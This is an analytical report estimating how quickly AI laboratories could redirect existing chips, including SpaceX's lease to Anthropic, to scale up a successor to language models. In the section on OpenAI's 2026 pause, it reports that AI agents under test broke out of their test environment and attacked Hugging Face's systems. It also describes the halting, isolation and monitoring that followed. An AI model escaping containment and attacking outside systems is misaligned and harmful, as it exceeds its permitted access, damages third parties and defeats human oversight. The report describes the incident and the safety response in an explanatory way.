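Elon Musk said in late May that SpaceX had asked for a short lease when renting Colossus capacity to Anthropic, and might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight" (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). He described a 180-day term with 90 days' notice on either side. Under the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus in June, either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so SpaceX could have had the chips back by early November.

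By October the two companies had changed these terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares their filings:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First possible notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest return of the chips | early November 2026 | early April and late May 2027 |

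Anthropic repeated the October terms in a filing on November 10 and expected to have all the capacity in December, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). If SpaceX discovered a successor method in early December 2026, it would therefore have to wait at least four months for the first of these chips and almost six for the rest, unless Anthropic agreed to give them up sooner.

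Recalling the chips would also be expensive, because SpaceX would lose about $9.3 billion in rent by using them itself for 90 days. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that one customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that if Anthropic left, it could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models. That makes the rent fairly safe for SpaceX, but it also means SpaceX would give up a lot of rent whenever it used the chips itself.

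SpaceX has since also leased capacity to Google and the AI startup Reflection AI, and now makes most of its AI revenue from renting out computing (CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). For now, Anthropic rather than SpaceX can redirect the chips Anthropic leases.

However, Anthropic could lose its SpaceX compute just when that compute became most valuable. SpaceX can give notice too, and it would have the strongest reason to do so if it found a better method or learned that Anthropic had one. Anthropic's other large suppliers also develop their own models. *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (RTTNews, 2026) cites reports that they increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, which makes new capacity harder to get. But its long contracts with them protect the capacity it already has.

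### Governments

Estimates of compute by country are much weaker than those by company. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that owns them and doesn't estimate where they are. The best-known count by location is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for Europe, the Gulf states and everyone else. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and the stock of computing power has since grown several times over.

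Governments own very little AI compute. El Capitan, a US nuclear-weapons supercomputer, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. JUPITER, Europe's leading public machine for AI, has about 24,000 comparable Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 25 times as much compute as the two machines combined. A government that wanted to do a very large run would need private companies' chips.

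The US government could draw on the most compute, because all five laboratories and the largest cloud companies are American. Its most relevant power is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically. The act lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of their other contracts. It also protects companies that comply from claims by customers whose contracts they fail to meet as a result, which would remove one of the main obstacles for a cloud company. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025. No president is publicly known to have used it to take over AI chips. A company could challenge such an order in court, and the government would still need people who could run the new method.

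China's defense mobilization law lets the state requisition private property, with compensation, once it has declared a mobilization. The government also has a lot of informal influence over Chinese technology companies. Its main difficulty is chip supply. US export controls have kept Nvidia from officially selling its best chips to China, and Huawei has become the country's largest source of AI computing power on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch warns that Huawei's chips may be slower in practice than their specifications suggest.

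Early in 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell its H200 in China, but in August its forecast for the next quarter still assumed no data-center revenue from the country, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought earlier are H20s, which Nvidia designed to satisfy the export controls. An H20 has more memory than an H100, which suits it to inference, but only about 15% of the arithmetic speed, so matching one H100 in pretraining would take about seven H20s. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and Epoch's figures leave out smuggled ones, so the country's developers have access to more chips than official sales imply.

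Most public figures for the Gulf states come from plans and export permits. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 90,000 H100e. The permits came with security and reporting conditions. A Gulf government could probably direct a state-backed company more easily than the US government could direct Google, but it would risk losing future shipments if it used the chips in a way the United States opposed.

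The next table compares the main holders. The company figures are for December 2025 unless it gives another date.

| Holder | Stock (H100e) | Freedom to redirect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 4 million owned; DeepMind uses 1.58 million | Days to weeks for DeepMind's research chips, up to years for leased ones | Cloud contracts and income from search and advertising |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million used | Days to weeks for the research half | Lost customers if it needs more than that |
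| Meta | Up to 2.3 million owned; its AI laboratory uses 1.0 million | Weeks for most of it | Lost advertising revenue |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million used | Days to weeks for the research share | Several chip types, and suppliers that compete with it |
| SpaceX | 1.5–2 million owned (September 2026) | At least four to six months for the chips leased to Anthropic | Notice periods and $3.1 billion a month in rent |
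| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Several million owned | Low until leases end | Contracts with AI laboratories and other customers |
| Chinese companies | No reliable total | High for their own chips, including under state pressure | Too few fast chips |
| Gulf companies | Permits for about 180,000 | High for the state, within the permits | Dependence on US approval |
| US government | Tens of thousands owned | Legal power over private chips, but untested for this purpose | Court challenges and lack of staff |
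| European public centers | Tens of thousands | Moderate, by delaying scientific projects | Small stock |

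## How fast a new method could scale on existing hardware

If OpenAI had discovered a successor method at the end of 2025, it could have used the method to train a model on about 870,000 H100e, the half of its fleet used for research. The run's total FLOP would depend on how efficiently the chips ran and for how long. Whether the run counted as an unusual jump would depend on which earlier run it was compared with.

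### The largest possible run

The calculation is

jump in scale = (share redirected × chips × peak speed × MFU × time) / largest earlier run.

Suppose OpenAI had used its whole fleet of 1.74 million H100e for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at an MFU of 35%. With 16-bit numbers, the run would have reached

1.74 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest earlier run was probably xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's whole fleet could therefore have trained a model with about nine times as much compute. Half the fleet would have provided less than five times as much, and a tenth would have allowed no increase.

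The next table changes one input at a time. It includes training runs of two months and nine months because Epoch AI assumes that runs last between two and nine months.

| Change from the 90-day run on the whole fleet | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 |
| Half the fleet | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 |
| A tenth of the fleet | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 |
| Low estimate of the fleet (1.25 million H100e) | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 6.7 |
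| High estimate of the fleet (2.19 million H100e) | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 12 |
| MFU of 15% | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 |
| MFU of 5%, as in some reinforcement learning | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 |
| Two months | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 6.2 |
| Nine months | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 28 |
| 8-bit numbers | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 19 |

Several modest changes can together remove most of the jump in scale. If half the fleet ran for two months at an MFU of 20%, it would reach only 1.8 times the scale of Grok 4.

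The calculation also treats the fleet as one machine, although OpenAI's chips are spread across many sites. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives a monthly figure for a single site. At 20 runs a month, three months comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.4 times Grok 4's training compute. A method that had to run at one site would therefore have had only a small jump in compute in 2025. This limit is rising quickly. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. In three months, that site alone could do almost three times as much computation as OpenAI's whole 2025 fleet.

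A company could also rent chips from others. In its study of scaling through 2030, Epoch AI assumes that a company could gather 10–40% of the existing supply for a distributed run. That share of the 12–16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 would allow a run 6 to 34 times the scale of Grok 4. A company that wanted 40% would have to outbid a large part of the industry.

These figures are from 2025, and OpenAI has since trained a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer identifies the 100,000 or more GPUs in that run as Grace Blackwell chips. At Epoch AI's figure of 2.53 H100e each, the run used about 250,000 H100e. If a later run had the same length and MFU, the jump in training compute would equal the ratio of the two runs' H100e counts. OpenAI's 2025 fleet had about seven times as many H100e as Astra's run. If the fleet has reached the 7 million H100e forecast for the end of 2026, it now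 has 28 times as many as the run, and half the fleet has 14 times as many. The fleet has probably grown faster than the largest run, so the possible jump is larger than it was a year ago.

The comparisons so far are with language models, but a successor method could make a much larger jump relative to its own earlier experiments. If researchers had tested it on 5,000 chips, OpenAI could have trained it at 174 times that scale using the half of its computing capacity devoted to research. How far this would surpass existing AI depends on how good the small version already was. The 5,000-chip run would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirty-seventh of Grok 4's total. If that were enough to match the best language models, the full 174-fold increase would go toward surpassing them. If the method needed as much compute as Grok 4 to match them, only a 4.7-fold increase would be left for surpassing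 them.

### How many copies the fleet could run

Once a model is finished, the same fleet can run it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so

copies = (chips × peak speed × utilization) / (2 × parameters used per token × tokens per second).

The table assumes 1.74 million H100e and model copies that each generate 50 tokens per second. It also assumes low utilization because memory usually limits inference. The largest model is Epoch AI's hypothetical model for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token.

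| Parameters used per token | Copies at 1% utilization | Copies at 5% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.7 million | 8.6 million |
| 1 trillion | 170,000 | 860,000 |
| 4 trillion | 43,000 | 220,000 |

The counts would be lower for copies working on very long texts, and a successor that wasn't a language model might need far more or far less computation per copy.

Distant sites and mixed types of chip are much less of a problem for running copies than for a large training run. At half a byte per parameter, the largest model in the table would take up 36 TB, which a company could send to another site in eight hours at 10 gigabits per second. The laboratory might not have to turn customers away, since it could move them from the old model to the new one. A large running overhang could therefore take effect within days or weeks of the end of training, even if the training had taken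 much longer to organise.

### The scale-up of reinforcement learning

The best observed case of a method scaling up on existing AI hardware is RL for reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. At the end of that year, the company had about 400,000 H100e, most of which it had presumably obtained for pretraining, other research and serving customers.

| Model | Release | Reported or estimated RL compute |
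|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| o3 | April 2025 | Ten times o1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About as much as its pretraining |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Perhaps ten times o3 |

The figure for o3 comes from a chart that OpenAI showed when it announced the model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that the presenters didn't explain what "compute" meant. The term almost certainly referred to RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on a difficult mathematics competition, and a model with so little total compute would have scored much worse. The full versions of o1 and o3 came out four months apart, but OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, so the time between the training runs may have been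 shorter.

The GPT-5 figure is a guess. Ord observed that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same results on two benchmarks, the difference he would expect from a tenfold increase in RL compute. If he is right, OpenAI increased RL compute about a hundredfold in the eight months between the full version of o1 and GPT-5. At the rate OpenAI was adding chips, its fleet would have grown only about 2.5-fold in that time. The remaining factor of 40 would have had to come from giving RL a larger share of the chips or using them more efficiently.

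A comparison across companies suggests an even steeper rise in RL compute. DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as o1, and its RL cost only about $1 million. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to RL, xAI used about 400 times as much for RL as DeepSeek had six months earlier. But if xAI's claim that pretraining and RL were equal refers to chip time instead of FLOP, the multiple is smaller, because chips do fewer operations per hour in RL than in pretraining.

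Hardware did not limit how quickly laboratories first scaled up reinforcement learning (RL). Even at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 5%, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 could have repeated all of DeepSeek-R1's RL in about eight hours. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions. Any leading laboratory could have afforded that much at once, but they took most of a year to reach it.

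Part of the delay came from choosing what to train on. Laboratories may have had to run many experiments in parallel to learn which problems and scoring methods worked, and these experiments could have cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI thinks the time needed to build RL environments is one reason developers couldn't scale faster than the estimated tenfold every four months.

RL compute could grow rapidly only until it made up a large part of training compute. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which grew roughly fourfold a year.

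This case supports the reserve view's claim that a method can scale much faster than the chip supply grows. It also supports the absorption view, because laboratories began scaling the method up as soon as it worked, in several steps that outsiders could see. The largest change in ability may not have depended on scale. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than to a lot more training compute.

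A successor to language models could take longer to scale than RL did. RL improved models that laboratories already had, and laboratories could sell the results through existing products. A method that began from scratch might need new training software, new data and new ways to measure progress.

### Delays that more chips don't remove

A laboratory will want to know how a method behaves at intermediate sizes before giving it hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to scale up in steps even when money is available. A 174-fold increase is a little more than two tenfold steps, so it would take about nine months at four months per step, the pace at which RL was scaled up.

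A laboratory could try to skip a step, but if a run on 870,000 H100e went wrong and nobody noticed for 30 days, it would lose chip time worth about $1.7 billion at October's rent of $2.74 an hour. It would also need time to find the cause before restarting. Companies rarely publish details of failed runs, so there is no good estimate of how often runs fail.

Collecting data can take several months. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories hire doctors, lawyers and other experts to design and grade RL tasks, usually on contracts of at least three months. More than 35 companies have started selling RL environments, but most have fewer than 20 employees and serve one to three customers. Some of the work is now automated. For programming, a model can insert errors into working code and keep those that make an existing test fail, which produces tasks much faster than people can write them. A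 successor method that learned from existing text or video could avoid much of this delay, but the delay might be longer if the method needed a new kind of data.

Connecting sites for a single training run takes further engineering. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, wrote that synchronous training of a large model at a single site was already approaching its limits, because power, permits and construction restricted the size of each site. Laboratories that have since built fast links between their sites could use them for a new method almost immediately. Others would have to build links or change the method so that sites exchanged results less often, and there is no typical figure for how long either takes.

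Displacing customers takes from days, for a laboratory's own free users, to about half a year, for the chips that SpaceX leases to Anthropic. A laboratory that needs only its research chips can avoid this delay.

The next table combines these delays in an invented schedule for a method that already works on 5,000 chips.

| Stage | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test at ten times the scale, while collecting data | 50,000 | 2 months |
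| Finish the data and prepare the large run | – | 1 month |
| Large run | 870,000 | 3 months |
| Safety tests and release | – | 1 month |

The jump would take seven months in total, and a failed attempt at the large run could easily add two more. Without existing chips, the developer would have to spend about $35 billion on new ones at $40,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that an investment of that size takes two to three years, so using existing chips could save the developer a year or two.

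### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then stopped some of its training, which is a rare public example of how quickly a laboratory can halt and restart large jobs.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped all research-cluster runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each workload separately. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, smaller training runs had resumed, but its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted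 the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

A laboratory can therefore stop a large job almost at once, but restarting it safely may take weeks. The delay came from safety work rather than from the chips. OpenAI was isolating its systems from the internet, expanding its monitoring and gathering more evidence that the models would behave as intended. A new method with dangerous abilities might require similar work, and researchers would have less experience with its behavior.

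The episode is much weaker evidence about how quickly a laboratory can move compute to another use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that other research and customer product work continued. OpenAI didn't disclose whether any of that work used the freed chips or whether they sat idle. It called the large run "planned" in one post and described it as restarted in the other, so it isn't clear how far the run had got before the pause.

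OpenAI's new monitoring also takes compute, equal to about 20% of the compute used for the inference it monitors. In Xiaomi's RL run, generating attempts made up 44% of the cost. If OpenAI's costs divide similarly, monitoring adds about 9% to the cost of an RL run. That would hardly change the size of a jump, so safety work mainly affects when the jump happens.

### Stalls and catch-up in other technologies

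AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in other technologies that resembled a hardware overhang. In the pattern described in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, stops its progress while an important input continues to improve. When the obstacle disappears, the technology advances quickly until it returns to its old trend.

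The land speed record came closest. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and the record rose little until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years. It didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people were trying to break the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner.

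AI Impacts found no good examples of fast catch-up after a pause and concluded that it is at least uncommon. It suggested this is because bans are rarely lifted completely, a pause drives away investors and talented people, and demand for an input falls when one of its main users stops growing. A pretraining stall wouldn't involve a ban, but the other two explanations would apply. Investors might leave, and chipmakers would have less reason to improve AI chips if their customers stopped ordering them.

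The search excluded pauses caused by technical difficulties within the technology, because it was about the effects of AI policy. Those cases are closer to a pretraining stall, and some showed catch-up. Progress in optical cables slowed before the fourth generation, which needed three separate changes to work together. Once engineers had made all three, performance rose quickly to the old trend. Progress in particle accelerators similarly slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up after physicists introduced a new one.

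These cases show that a technology can recover quickly from a technical stall, but not that a stock of unused inputs sped up the recovery. A new cable design can explain the whole improvement. To support the reserve view, we would need a case in which the new design spread or scaled up faster because suitable equipment was already there.

Readers raised several objections. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog argued that progress in most technologies is limited by the pace of research into them, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is much weaker in a pretraining stall, because more computing power no longer helps enough.

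A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* argued that overhangs are a normal part of technological development. In their example, the steam engine existed as a toy in antiquity but became useful only after people had better metals, more wealth and more scientific knowledge. When James Watt and others solved the last problem, the other inputs were already available. The post's author replied that a series of new designs can look like a pause followed by catch-up even though the mechanism is different.

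A third participant described how accelerators improved after a new design was introduced. The first few machines improved modestly, the next few improved the most, and the last few improved little. If AI follows this pattern, a successor method might need several rounds of improvement before a very large run was worth its cost. Part of the potential jump would then happen during those rounds, before the large run.

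The search is also weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of graphs. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and few technologies have a major input that other industries keep improving during a pause. AI Impacts found many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but it doesn't say in how many of them the inputs had improved. Its result is a good reason not to assume that an overhang will follow a given pause, but it isn't enough to estimate a reliable probability for AI.

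### How the jump compares with ordinary growth

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, OpenAI could train at nine times the scale after 19 months without redirecting any chips from other work. The next table converts the possible jumps into months of ordinary growth.

| Chips redirected | Earlier run | Jump | Equivalent ordinary growth |
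|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | Grok 4 | 4.7× | 13 months |
| All of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | Grok 4 | 9.4× | 19 months |
| Half of a fleet of 7 million H100e | GPT-6 Astra | 14× | 23 months |
| Half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | A test on 5,000 chips | 174× | 45 months |

If the jump takes seven months to organise, ordinary growth would have provided a factor of 2.25 in that time. A 4.7-fold jump would then be only about twice the usual increase, and using a whole fleet would give about four times the usual increase. A 174-fold increase in seven months would be very unusual, but RL compute also grew unusually fast, increasing tenfold in about four months when ordinary growth would have given a factor of 1.6.

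Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about language models in 2025. It thought laboratories could increase training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if the supply of chips grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share of their computing capacity. That implies enough reserve to increase training compute roughly 5 to 25 times, a range that includes most of the estimates in the table. But Epoch expected laboratories to use this reserve gradually.

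A jump in compute also doesn't produce an equal jump in ability. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon on software tasks had grown at nearly the same rate. In their model, larger training runs account for only about half of the growth in time horizon, so increasing training compute 9.4-fold would make the time horizon about 3.2 times as long, which is about a year of progress at the old rate. Users might not find that revolutionary. A successor method might gain much more from the same compute.

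A laboratory with a hardware overhang may still recover only part of the time its research has lost. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose compute quadruples every year and whose research speed rises with the square root of the compute it uses. If the laboratory starts a year late, it can follow the original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still uses half, it has four times as much research compute at each point after starting as it would have had without the delay, and works twice as fast. By the same equation, a path that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11, so the laboratory finishes five months late instead of twelve. Gan is modelling a pause for safety research during a period when AI is already speeding up AI development, and the model's numbers come from other forecasters' judgments.

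A laboratory can make this kind of jump only once. After it gives a successor method most of its research chips, further growth depends on diverting chips that serve customers or buying new ones. If companies had cut their orders during the stall, new data centers might be one to three years away. The method could then advance very quickly for several months, but more slowly than AI does today for the next year or two, unless better algorithms compensated for the shortage of chips.
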